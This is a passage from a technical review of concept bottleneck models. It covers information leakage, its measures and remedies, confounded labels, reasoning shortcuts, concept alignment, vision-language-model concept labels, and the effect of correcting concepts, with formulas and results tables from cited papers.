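Parisini and colleagues checked these scores against a separate sign of leakage. They replaced all of a model's predicted concepts with the true values, which removes any leaked hints, and compared its accuracy with that of a task predictor trained on true values from the start. Two of their models classified computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, and both predicted the concepts and the answer with perfect accuracy. When given true concept values, one matched the predictor trained on them and the other was 67 percentage points less accurate. The models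 differed only in the weight λ that training gave to the concept labels, which was 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second. Both leakage scores distinguished the two models.

Across eight datasets, the correlation between the CTL score and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was always statistically significant. The ICL score tracked the shortfall somewhat less well. An older metric, the oracle impurity score, measures how well a concept's representation predicts the other true concepts. It was well above zero even for hard, independently trained models, which Parisini and colleagues treat as free of leakage. It also does not measure information about the answer.

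The CTL score can still miss leakage because it compares only the total information that a concept's predicted and true values carry about the answer. A badly predicted concept loses some of that information, and if a leaked hint makes up for the loss, the score is zero. The score also covers only one concept at a time, so it can't detect a hint that appears only when several values are combined.

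Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, use a different test to cover combinations of concepts. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, weakest first. For every ℓ from one to the full number of concepts, they train one simple classifier on the true values of the first ℓ concepts and another on the predicted values. The leakage score is the average advantage of the predicted values over the true ones, counting only positive gaps and rescaling so that the maximum is 1. They applied their tests to models that take concept labels from a vision-language model, a system trained on images and text, instead of from human annotators. These models often gave correct answers from low-quality concepts.

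With their own scores, Parisini and colleagues traced leakage to four causes:

- **Weak concept supervision.** Raising λ reduces leakage, but in their experiments it never reached zero, and above about 10 training sometimes failed or leakage rose again.
- **A representation with too much room.** Raw scores leaked more than probabilities, which leaked more than a plain yes or no.
- **An incomplete concept set.** Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
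- **A task predictor that is too simple.** The encoder can then do part of the computation and hide the result in the concept values. This increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons.

Concept embeddings have the most room for information beyond the concept itself. Because the vectors have many dimensions, Parisini and colleagues could not compare them fairly with yes-or-no labels, so they instead compared how much information the vectors held about the answer across models. Models with more of this information gave more accurate answers, while concept accuracy made no such difference. Stronger concept supervision also increased the information each vector held about the other concepts, whereas it reduced this information in ordinary bottlenecks.

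They also found what they call alignment leakage in concept embedding models. During training, random corrections always select the vector that matches the truth, v⁺ or v⁻, so that vector can come to hold more information about the answer. A correction then improves the prediction partly by selecting the vector with more information, and a user could mistake this improvement for the effect of the concept. The leakage appeared on the bird dataset and one artificial dataset, but not on three others.

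### Hard concepts and independent training

In the wing example, a threshold turns 0.9 and 0.8 into the same yes, so the task predictor can no longer use the difference between the scores to tell the two birds apart. But if the encoder wrongly reports "no wings" for most penguins, the hard value separates the birds again, and a task predictor trained on the encoder's predictions will learn to exploit the mistake. Independent training prevents this because the task predictor learns from true labels and never sees the encoder's mistakes in training. Independent training alone doesn't remove the extra information from soft scores, but it gives the predictor no opportunity to learn a cut-off such as 0.85. The two remedies therefore work best together, and Parisini and colleagues combine them in the "hard" models they use as a leak-free reference.

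Mahinpei and colleagues doubt that even hard concepts solve the problem, because they found that a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the digit images. This is a fair warning about using a predictor's accuracy to judge whether its concepts are relevant. But it isn't leakage in the sense used here, since the true values of those concepts already contain the information.

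Both remedies reduce accuracy. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) found that a soft, jointly trained bottleneck identified the species of birds correctly 70.8% of the time, and a hard, independently trained one 64.4%. Missing concepts can't explain this gap, because Parisini and colleagues found that a task predictor given all the true bird concepts was right every time. More likely, the encoder makes mistakes, and a threshold removes the information about uncertainty that would have let the task predictor give those mistakes less weight.

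The loss in accuracy can be far larger when concepts really are missing. Almudévar and colleagues gave models too few concepts to determine the shape of an object in a picture. An ordinary bottleneck still classified the shape correctly 99.9% of the time, while two designs that restrict what passes from the concept layer to the task predictor were correct 24.2% of the time. They argue that this drop should not count against a model, since the lost accuracy never came from the concepts. That is right if the aim is to learn what the concepts contribute, but a doctor who needs the diagnosis still needs the accuracy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues instead that leakage can be benign, because a leaky model can still explain part of its answer and respond well to corrections.

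### Penalising the extra information

Almudévar and colleagues locate the fault in the training objective. It penalises a unit from which one can't recover the concept, but not a unit that contains more than the concept. In the worst case, a unit could encode the whole image and satisfy the objective perfectly. They therefore add a penalty on I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information that unit Zⱼ holds about the image X once the true concept Cⱼ is known. Training maximises

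log p(answer) + β × Σ log p(concept j) − γ × Σ D(p(zⱼ | x) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ)),

with both sums over the concepts. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It compares the unit's value given the image with its value given only the true concept. Under the distributions that Almudévar and colleagues choose, the last term reduces to a squared distance between the encoder's score and a fixed target, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. In the wing example, it would pull eagles and penguins towards the same score. It also settles which number a user should enter for a correction, which Koh and colleagues had to choose from percentiles.

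To test the penalty, they left some image properties off the concept list and measured how much the concept layer revealed about them. The table gives the share of uncertainty about these properties that the layer removes beyond what the true concepts remove.

| Images | Leakage, standard model | Leakage, strongest penalty | Task accuracy, standard model | Task accuracy, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
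| MPI3D (known factors) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (known factors) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The penalty eliminated the measured leakage in the two sets of simple images but hardly reduced it in CIFAR-10. Concept accuracy on the birds fell by only half a point, so the lost task accuracy had depended mostly on information other than the concepts. The standard model had also kept information that the task didn't need, such as the viewing angle in Shapes3D. Its concept layer's output reduced uncertainty about that angle by 20.6%. Some leakage therefore arises because nothing in training removes the information, even if nothing rewards keeping it.

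A low score in this test doesn't prove that a model is free of leakage. The hidden properties on Shapes3D were the colours of the floor and wall. With the weakest penalty, measured leakage fell to 2.5%, yet the model still named every shape correctly. The model with the strongest penalty named only about 30% correctly, so information about the shape itself must have leaked into the weakly penalised model without affecting its score.

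Galliamov and colleagues penalise a different quantity. Their objective is to maximise

I(Z; Ĉ) + I(Ĉ; Y) − β × I(X; Ĉ),

where Z is the network's internal representation of the image and Ĉ the concept values it produces. They derive two versions for training, one that replaces the information terms with entropies and one that estimates I(X; Ĉ) directly.

A short calculation shows how this differs from the other penalty. Since the encoder sees only the image, everything that a concept value reveals about the image divides into two parts:

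I(X; Ĉ) = I(C; Ĉ) + I(X; Ĉ | C).

The first part is information about the true concept C, which the value should contain, and the second is leakage. Almudévar and colleagues penalise only the leakage. Galliamov and colleagues penalise the sum and rely on the other terms to preserve useful information. But one of those terms, I(Ĉ; Y), rewards any information about the answer, including a hint like the gap between 0.9 and 0.8. Penalising the sum is therefore better suited to removing irrelevant detail than to stopping information about the answer from bypassing the concept.

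Their results fit this reading. Accuracy rose for all six model types on the birds, for instance from 70.8% to about 72.7% for the soft joint bottleneck, and on a third dataset, aPY, it rose from 79.7% to as much as 86.0%. A penalty that removed task-relevant leakage should have lowered accuracy or left it unchanged unless it also improved the concepts, but concept accuracy barely moved. Galliamov and colleagues do report less leakage, with the soft joint model's oracle impurity score falling from 4.69 to about 2.0, but that score doesn't measure information about the answer. They also found that some ordinary bottlenecks held less information about the image than the penalised versions, and suggest that the ordinary models compress too much and discard useful features. In those cases, a smaller I(X; Ĉ) can't explain why the penalised models did better.

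### When the labels themselves are confounded

All these remedies assume that the concept labels are correct. Suppose annotators tick "dark wings" more often for photographs taken at dusk, when everything looks darker. The light affects both the image and the label, so an encoder can match the labels well by measuring the light. Neither a threshold nor an information penalty will help, because the unwanted information is in the labels the encoder is trained to match.

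Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, looked for this problem in the bird data. They predicted each of 312 attributes once from the photograph and once from the species alone. For 112 of them, the photograph was the better guide. This could be due to noise in the labels or to a hidden confounder, though real differences between birds of the same species would have the same effect. To represent the confounder, they write

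- d = f₁(y) + ε_d
- c = d + h(u)
- x = f₂(u, d) + f₃(y) + ε_x

where y is the class, d the concept free of confounding, c the label that annotators recorded, x the image and u the confounder, such as the light. The ε terms are random noise.

Their method for removing u comes from instrumental-variable estimation. An instrument is a variable that is related to the one under study but independent of the confounder, so whatever it predicts about that variable is free of confounding. Bahadori and Heckerman use the class as the instrument. Taking the average of c within each class gives

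E[c | y] = f₁(y) + a constant,

because the confounder has the same average effect in every class. In the first stage, they predict the concept labels from the class. In the second, they train the encoder to predict those results, instead of the original labels, from the image. The task predictor then learns from the encoder's output as usual.

The method depends on strong assumptions. The confounder must be independent of the class, which is plausible for dusk but not for a background of water, since ducks appear on water more often than woodpeckers do. Its effect must add to the label's effect. Causation must run from class to concept to image, which suits bird species but not the knee data, where radiologists assign the grade partly from the bone spurs and a poor X-ray could distort both. A textbook instrument would also affect the image only through the concepts, but here the term f₃(y)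 lets the class affect the image directly, to allow for an incomplete concept set. Bahadori and Heckerman fit the route through the concepts first and leave the rest for a later step, so the division between the two routes is partly their choice.

On artificial data that satisfied these assumptions, the method estimated the true concepts more accurately than ordinary training did, and ordinary training's error did not disappear with more data. With enough data, the method recovered the concepts perfectly only when the confounder and the class affected separate directions of the concept space. These results support the algebra, but they can't show that the assumptions hold for real photographs.

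Averaging by class also discards every real difference between members of a class, much like Koh and colleagues' majority vote for each species. It can even create the leak described at the start of this section. If annotators tick "has wings" for 90% of eagle photographs and 80% of penguin photographs, the encoder's new training targets are 0.9 for eagles and 0.8 for penguins.

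## Are the learned concepts the ones their names say?

A concept can also be wrong even without carrying extra information, because the model may have learnt a different variable from the one in the name. The model's answers may still be right when this happens.

Suppose two switches control a staircase light, which is on when exactly one switch is up. This rule is the exclusive-or of two yes-or-no concepts, "left switch up" and "right switch up". A model has to predict from a photograph of the switches whether the light is on. Its developers program the rule into the task predictor but train the encoder only on whether the light was on. The encoder could then learn to report every raised switch as down and every lowered switch as up. If only the left switch is up, the model reports that only the right one is, and the rule still gives "on". If both are up, it reports that neither is, and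 the rule correctly gives "off". Both concepts are wrong in every photograph, but the prediction about the light is always right, so more data about the light can't reveal the error.

Correcting a concept can make a right answer wrong. In one case, only the left switch is up, but the model reports "left switch down", so a user changes it to "up". The model now has both switches up, and its answer changes from the correct "on" to "off".

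### Reasoning shortcuts

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) call an encoder a reasoning shortcut if it fits the training answers as well as any encoder could, but its concepts don't match the true ones. They study neuro-symbolic models, in which the developer supplies the rule for deriving the answer from the concepts, and training normally uses no concept labels. In their driving example, a car has to stop for red lights and for pedestrians. An encoder that reports pedestrians as red lights still makes the car stop whenever it should. The mistake becomes dangerous if somebody reuses the encoder in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency.

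To count the shortcuts in a task, they describe the encoder as a map α from true concept values g to reported ones. If β is the rule, the number of maps that get every training answer right is

Σ 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data], summed over all maps α,

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. One of these maps is the correct one, and the others are shortcuts. The count assumes that the image determines the concepts and that the concepts determine the answer. On the staircase, the switches have four combinations of positions, and the encoder can report each in two ways that give the right answer. That makes 2⁴ = 16 maps, of which 15 are shortcuts.

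Most of the 15 require the encoder to process both switches together. If it processes each switch separately, only two maps remain, the correct one and the one that flips both. Marconato and colleagues call this restriction disentanglement and tested it on the exclusive-or of three concepts. Every model they trained to near-perfect accuracy without it had learnt a shortcut, even though the training data contained all combinations of concepts, while none trained with it had. But the restriction alone can't fix the staircase model, which has only two concepts. If one network reads all three concepts and flips them all, the answer flips too, so training on the answers rules this out. Flipping two concepts leaves the answer unchanged.

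### What removes the ambiguity

When the encoder reads each switch separately, the developers need only one concept label. Labeling the left switch in one photograph rules out flipping the left concept, and the answers then rule out flipping the right one. Without this restriction, the developers would need to label one switch in each of the four combinations, and the answer would determine the other switch's position.

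A second task can replace the labels. Suppose the model also has to predict an alarm that sounds only when both switches are up. Flipping both concepts then makes the alarm prediction wrong whenever the switches are in the same position. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, which explains why the second task works. In its example, an encoder has to learn four digits from addition rules, and exchanging two of the digits leaves every rule satisfied, so extra supervision helps if it breaks that symmetry.

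Experiments by Marconato and colleagues show how much the choice of supervision matters. They trained three types of model to add two handwritten digits, using only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, all with two even or two odd digits. An encoder trained on these pairs can swap even digits for odd ones and still get every sum right. They scored sums and digits by F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases found. The models scored between 85% and 99% on the sums but below 1% on the digits, even though the encoder read each digit separately. Adding concept labels raised the digit score of one type to 22% but did not improve the other two. Those two reached 88% and 99% when the researchers also added a penalty that encouraged the encoder to use all digits equally often.

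In another experiment, each model predicted both the sum and the product of the digits. The digit score was then at least 98% for all three types of model, versus about zero for models that predicted only the sum. Developers can rarely find a second task that fits so well. For real driving scenes with 21 concepts, using concept labels raised the concept score from 39% to 61% but lowered the score on the driving decision from 71% to 68%.

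### When the model also learns the rule

A standard concept bottleneck model learns its task predictor, so mistakes in the encoder and the predictor can cancel out. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) counts the shortcuts for a task that asks whether the sum of two digits is odd. With digits from 0 to 4, there are 64 shortcuts if the rule is fixed and about 100,000 if the model learns it.

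Concept labels for every example remove the encoder's part of the problem, but the predictor can still learn the wrong rule. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck model on pairs of digits that were both even, both odd, or odd followed by even. They then tested it on even digits followed by odd ones, a combination it had never seen. In some versions they also trained the predictor directly on the true concept values, as independent training does. The table gives the F1 score for the answer, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

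| Concept labels | Predictor also trained on true concepts | Familiar kinds of pair | New kind of pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| None | Yes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| All | No | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| All | Yes | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The first three models look equally good on familiar pairs. The third has a label for every digit but still fails on most new pairs, so supervising the concepts doesn't guarantee that the model combines them correctly. Similarly, when two concepts always occur together in training, the predictor can use just one of them, and a user who overwrites the other will wrongly conclude that it has no effect.

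Bortolotti and colleagues also prove that training on the answers alone must succeed under certain conditions. The image must determine the concepts, the concepts must determine the answer, and the predictor must not gain confidence by spreading probability over concept values that lead to different answers. If these conditions hold and the count of shortcuts for the task is zero, every model that fits the data perfectly has what they call the intended semantics. This is an identifiability result, meaning that the data and assumptions leave only one possible solution, up to harmless relabelling.

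The relabelling can mislead a user who relies on the names. Under the definition, the learned concepts may be in a different order and their values may be renamed, as long as the predictor reverses the changes. The staircase model that reports raised switches as down therefore still has the intended semantics. Its concepts separate the right cases, but establishing which value means "up" requires a label or a person.

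The theorem's conditions are also hard to meet. A concept bottleneck model trained without concept labels recovered the digits almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99, when the task was to predict their sum, which allows no shortcuts. The score fell to 0.09 when the task was only to predict whether the sum was odd. Several popular remedies, such as requiring the model to reconstruct the image from its concepts, did not improve concept quality on that task.

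### A causal definition of the right variable

Koh and colleagues warned that a learned concept can match its labels even if it relies on a spurious cue. If every crow in the data has black wings and a black beak, a "black wing" concept that responds to the beak will be correct for all of them. Editing a crow's beak to white would reveal the error, because the concept's prediction would change even though the wings were still black.

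Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, build this kind of experiment into their definition. They assume that true factors G, such as wing colour and beak colour, cause the image, from which the encoder computes the machine variables M. A machine variable Mⱼ is disentangled if there is a factor Gᵢ that fully shields it from the others. Once somebody has fixed Gᵢ, forcing the other factors to any values must leave Mⱼ as it was. The definition measures violations by the distance

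d( p(Mⱼ | do(Gᵢ = gᵢ)), p(Mⱼ | do(Gᵢ = gᵢ, all other factors = g′)) ).

The measure is the largest distance over all settings g′, averaged over the values of Gᵢ. For the "black wing" concept, fixing the wing colour and repainting the beak changes the value, so wing colour doesn't shield it. Beak colour does, so the concept is disentangled but has the wrong name. The "has wings" score from the previous section fails the test because of leakage. It responds to both the presence of the wings and their visibility, so neither factor shields it from the other.

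Disentanglement therefore isn't enough to justify a name. The flipped switches pass the test, since each concept depends on only one switch. A variable that depended only on temperature would also pass, even if it returned 3 for cold, 1 for mild and 2 for hot. Marconato, Passerini and Teso require a stronger property, alignment. They explain it with a "name transfer game", in which a person tries to apply the names of her own concepts to the machine's variables. She could easily transfer "temperature" to a variable that rises whenever the weather gets warmer, but not to the scrambled one.

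Whether a concept is aligned with its name always depends on the person interpreting it. "Intraepithelial" is a useful concept for a doctor but meaningless to most patients. Even a familiar word can mislead someone reading the model's explanation if the annotators who labelled the data used it differently.

The simplest version of the definition assumes that the person's concepts can change independently of one another. An object's colour and shape can, even if the way the pictures were collected makes them correlated. For concepts that affect one another, such as smoking and bronchitis, the paper connects alignment to causal abstraction, the study of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a more detailed one.

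### Concepts without a label for every example

*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) proves that concepts can be recovered from the structure of the data when the data come in several suitably selected collections. This could help when labels are expensive.

They assume that every image x comes from a hidden list of numbers z and that different lists give different images. A concept is a direction a in the space of these lists, and the amount of the concept in an image is the product ⟨a, z⟩. For example, one direction may stand for redness. The researchers start from a general collection of images, in which z has the distribution p(z), and then keep only those that appear to have a chosen level of redness, b. The selected collection has the distribution

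p_C(z) ∝ q(b − ⟨a, z⟩) · p(z),

where q describes the errors people make in judging redness.

The formula shows why correlated properties need not cause confusion. Suppose most of the red objects are cars. The selected collection will contain many cars, but a car and a chair that are equally red are equally likely to be selected. Dividing p_C(z) by p(z) leaves q(b − ⟨a, z⟩), which depends only on redness. Comparing the two collections therefore gives information about redness that neither gives by itself.

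Rajendran and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, n one-dimensional concepts require only n + 2 such collections, while earlier guarantees typically required as many as there are numbers in the hidden list. The concepts must point in linearly independent directions, so that none is a combination of the others. The method recovers each concept up to its scale and starting point, so a learned value might equal three times the true redness plus two. The scale can also be negative, so that the value falls as redness rises. A user would still have to find out which values correspond to red before correcting the concept.

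The guarantee also depends on how people select the images. The method doesn't need every concept labeled in each image, but for it to learn redness, someone has to pick out the red images. If that person is actually picking shiny images, the method will recover shininess and the developers will call it redness. The researchers tested the recovery on synthetic data, where the true concepts were known and this mistake could not occur.

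*Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) treats naming as a separate step. It starts from a method that has already identified the underlying causal variables, up to their order and a transformation of each. It then uses labels to match each variable to a human concept and fits one regression per concept to translate the variable's values into the concept's. Labels are needed only for the names and scales, which is an easier task than training a whole encoder. But if the first step has mixed two causal variables together, a regression on one variable at a time can't separate them.

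### Does the value come from the right part of the image?

The causal definition requires interventions on the world, which are rarely possible for a collection of photographs. An easier check is to alter the parts of an image that should not matter to a concept and see whether the model's prediction for that concept changes. A model satisfies locality if its prediction for a concept such as "black wing" depends only on the relevant part of the image.

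*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) reports that standard concept bottleneck models generally don't limit themselves to the relevant part of the input when predicting a concept. It attributes this partly to training data with too few combinations of concepts, which let the encoder predict the labels correctly without telling the concepts apart. The bird data are an extreme case, because after the majority vote every bird of a species has the same labels. An encoder that identified each species by its beak could predict all 112 attributes correctly without using any information from the wings, and would fail only on a bird with unusual plumage.

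The paper recommends larger datasets with more varied combinations, smaller models that are less likely to fit accidental patterns, and designs with richer representations, such as concept embeddings. However, embeddings also have the most room for leakage. The evidence comes from two real-world datasets, so it doesn't show how common the problem is in medicine, where a concept such as a bone spur has a definite location that a doctor can check.

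### Concept labels from vision-language models

Debole and colleagues also tested concept labels from vision-language models by comparing them with the existing labels for artificial pictures of coloured shapes (42 concepts), photographs of celebrities (39 concepts) and the bird photographs (112 concepts). In the table, the first number is precision, the share of the models' "yes" labels that are right. The second is recall, the share of true "yes" labels that the models found.

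| System | Shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The systems did worst on the shapes, although "red wall" is a much simpler concept than most of the bird attributes. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial pictures were too unlike the systems' training images. Larger vision-language models might do better, but the researchers left testing them to future work.

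The LLaVA labels are hard to interpret because the prompt named the image's class before asking about the concept. For the faces, the class was the person's gender, which the finished model also had to predict. A label for "wearing lipstick" could therefore reflect the stated gender instead of the photograph. This may help explain why the model trained on these labels had a leakage score of 0.99 out of 1. For the birds, LLaVA could answer from general knowledge about the named species.

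The researchers then trained concept bottleneck models on the different labels, using the same list of concepts each time. The task was to detect a red pill-shaped object, or to identify a celebrity's gender or a bird's species. The table gives the F1 score for the task, then the AUC for the concepts.

| Source of concept labels | Shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human or known labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
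| CLIP scores, used to train an encoder | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| CLIP scores, used directly | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |
| LLaVA | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |

On the face images, every model trained on machine labels matched or beat the standard model's task accuracy, despite having much worse concepts. Some of the shape models with bad concepts did have lower task accuracy, but the face results show that task accuracy is not a reliable check on concept quality.

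Random values would have an AUC of about 0.5, and ten of the twelve concept scores for machine labels are lower than that. A score far below 0.5 normally means that the value tends to be higher when the concept is absent. Such a value can be as informative as a correct one, so the low scores show that the values don't match their names, but not that the values are uninformative.

Developers often have a language model write the list of concepts, which introduces some that can't be identified from a photograph of a bird. Debole and colleagues found "a Mohs hardness of 10", "loud, rasping voice" and "a trackpad or mouse" among the published concepts for classifying birds. A unit with one of these names can still affect the prediction, but it must be responding to something else.

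Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) reviewed the ten datasets that appear most often in 123 papers on concept bottleneck models. They judged the concepts subjective in eight of the ten and found annotation errors or uncertainty in six. The bird dataset, which 72 of the papers used, had both problems, along with missing labels. When a machine label and a human label disagree, the human one may therefore be wrong. To avoid this, Skirzyński and colleagues generate pictures of fictional robots with nine body parts. The true shape of each part is known because the program drew it. Researchers can use these pictures to tell a model's failures from errors in the labels, but not to measure how well a model would recognise a bone spur.

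### When a missing concept distorts the others

The meaning of a learned concept can also depend on which other concepts are on the list. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, imagine a traveller who believes that the Earth is flat and describes her position by her distances from the North and South Poles. She expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. When she dives into the ocean, both shrink, and she cannot make sense of this without the concept of depth.

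They call a missing concept frustrating if its relations to two named concepts imply the opposite of how those two are actually related. In photographs of gulls and terns, for example, white upperparts and a gull-like shape tend to go together. A solid wing pattern, the missing concept, is more common in birds with white upperparts but less common in those with a gull-like shape. Judging by the wing pattern alone, one would expect white upperparts to be less common in birds with a gull-like shape.

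To detect this, the researchers compare the directions of the named concepts in a network's internal representation with unnamed features that a second network has extracted from it. Their measure of similarity runs from −1 to 1 and gives most weight to directions that affect the answer. Two named concepts r and l are frustrated by an unnamed feature j if

sign(Z_rl) ≠ sign(S_rj · S_lj),

where Z_rl is the similarity between the named concepts, and S_rj and S_lj are their similarities to the feature. The frustration score for the pair is the size of S_rj · S_lj for the feature that contradicts them most strongly.

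In 600 simulated datasets, frustration, where a missing concept contradicts the named ones, made concept bottleneck models less accurate on both the task and the named concepts. It also distorted the correlations among the predicted concepts. An ordinary network did about equally well whether the missing concept contradicted or reinforced the named ones, so the frustrated task wasn't harder in itself. Leaving a concept out can therefore also make a model's predictions of the named concepts worse.

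The evidence from real data is weaker. Parisini and colleagues trained models on the gulls and terns with two concepts and then with all three, and did the same for detecting sarcasm in news headlines. The frustration score fell in both cases when they added the third concept, with a p-value of 0.0488. That is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and it comes from ten overlapping splits of the same data. The researchers had also chosen concepts they already knew conflicted. The tests suggest that the score responds to a known gap in the list, but they don't show that it can find a gap nobody has noticed, which is what a developer would want it to do.

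## Does correcting a concept improve the prediction?

The main practical reason for giving a model concepts is that people can correct them, and researchers also use these corrections to test the concepts. But a better prediction after a correction is only weak evidence that the concept matches its name, that the model uses it as a person would, or that it causes the outcome.

### The correction curve

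The standard test follows the one Koh and colleagues ran on the knee X-rays, except that a program makes the corrections instead of a user. The program corrects one concept per case, then two, and so on up to the full list, and researchers plot task accuracy against the number of corrections. They call a model intervenable if accuracy rises with more corrections.

The curve is an average, so it can rise while some answers get worse. If a correction fixes fifteen answers in a hundred and spoils five, accuracy rises by ten points. The program also overwrites concepts the model already had right. A soft concept with a probability of 0.7 becomes 1, which removes the model's uncertainty along with any leaked information in the 0.7. Part of a rise or fall in accuracy can therefore come from rounding rather than correcting mistakes.

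The order of corrections also matters, because no doctor will check a hundred attributes. Asking first about the concept the encoder is least sure of can waste questions on concepts that barely affect the prediction. Suppose a model's severity score adds 2 points for a narrowed joint and 0.2 points for a rough bone edge, and the encoder gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Checking the bone edge changes the score by 0.1 whether or not the edge is rough. Checking the joint changes it by 0.2 if the joint is narrowed, which has a 90% chance, and by 1.8 if it isn't, for an average of 0.36. Checking the joint is therefore more useful, even though the encoder is surer about it.

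*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) compared several rules for choosing which concept to correct next. The rules' performance varied considerably with the effort each correction took, the training method and the type of data, among other things. Correction curves are therefore hard to compare unless they come from the same rule.

Other researchers changed the training instead. The concept embedding model of 2022 received random corrections during training, and *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) developed that idea further. Verghese and colleagues consider it a drawback that such methods need an extra, computationally demanding model to sample the corrections.

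### Correcting a network that has no concepts

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned the curve into a formula. They define intervenability as

E[ L(ŷ, y) − L(ŷ′, y) ],

where L is the task loss, y the true answer, ŷ the model's prediction and ŷ′ its prediction after the correction. The average runs over the test cases and over whatever rule picks the corrections. If corrections lower the loss from 0.7 to 0.4, intervenability is 0.3, and a negative value means that they do damage.

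They also applied corrections to ordinary networks, which have no concept layer. They first train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concepts from the activations z in one of the network's middle layers. When a user enters the concept values c′, the method searches for new activations z′ that minimise

λ × (the probe's error on c′) + (the distance from z to z′).

The first term makes the edited activations, z′, consistent with the user's correction, and the second keeps them close to the originals. The rest of the network then computes its answer from z′. The original network learnt without concept labels, so this method needs only a small set of images that have them. Laguna and colleagues then fine-tuned the later layers to give the right answer from the edited activations. On chest X-rays, the fine-tuned networks benefited more from corrections than concept bottleneck models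 did.

These results show that correcting a concept can improve the prediction even if the model does not reason through that concept. Before fine-tuning, nobody had trained the network to use "edema" as a step towards its answer. The probe finds activations that correlate with edema in the data, and these may also represent things that occur alongside it. Fine-tuning then teaches the network to respond to the edits, so a better correction curve afterwards partly reflects that training.

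### The case for benign leakage

Many researchers expected leakage to spoil corrections, because overwriting a concept would also overwrite the extra information in its value. Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga disputes this in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. He argues that a model with an incomplete concept set needs information from outside the true concepts to be accurate, and that the useful question is where the model keeps it. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions.

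The following conditions apply to a model with predicted concepts Ĉ and a residual channel Z. C is the set of true concepts, X is the input, Y is the answer, and the subscript −i means all concepts except the i-th.

- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; Z | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residual contains everything in the input that helps to predict the answer and that the true concepts leave out.
- **Localisation:** I(Y; Ĉᵢ | Z, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). Each predicted concept adds as much information about the answer as the true concept would, so the residual doesn't already contain a copy of it.

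To encourage sufficiency, Espinosa Zarlenga adds the endpoint loss to training, which is the task loss after a program has corrected every concept. His proof is short. With the usual log loss, the lowest loss that any task predictor can reach from the true concepts and the residual is

H(Y | C, Z) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; Z | C).

Training can't change the first term on the right, so it can lower the loss only by raising the second, which is the information that sufficiency requires. The proof assumes that a correction replaces the concept without disturbing the residual. Localisation has no comparable proof. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it occurs because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading a concept from the place where it is corrected is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere.

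His experiments used the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. One model had a residual channel of 500 unnamed units. Corrections did not improve its accuracy without the endpoint loss, but they did when that loss was weighted heavily. It named the species correctly 73.3% of the time before any corrections, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck, and it predicted the concepts almost equally well.

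Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species in each model's task predictor. The two models shared 4.3 of the five on average, about as many as two independent bottlenecks with different random starting points (4.5). Without the endpoint loss, the overlap was 2.0. He concludes that the leaky model uses its concepts much as the leak-free one does. This is reasonable evidence about the most important concepts, but it leaves out the combined effect of hundreds of smaller weights. The 26-point advantage in accuracy must come largely from information that the named concepts don't contain.

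In another experiment, he picked 22 units of an ordinary network and trained it with the endpoint loss, so the later layers often received true concept values through those units. He never penalised the units for predicting the concepts wrongly, but they came to predict them with an average AUC of 0.81, and correcting them improved the network's answers. Accuracy can therefore rise with corrections even if the encoder was never trained to match the concept labels.

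### Corrections that do harm

Later in 2026, Verghese and colleagues, with Espinosa Zarlenga as a co-author, proved that sufficiency and localisation do not make corrections safe. They define the intervention harm of correcting a set S of concepts as

η(S) = R_S − R_∅,

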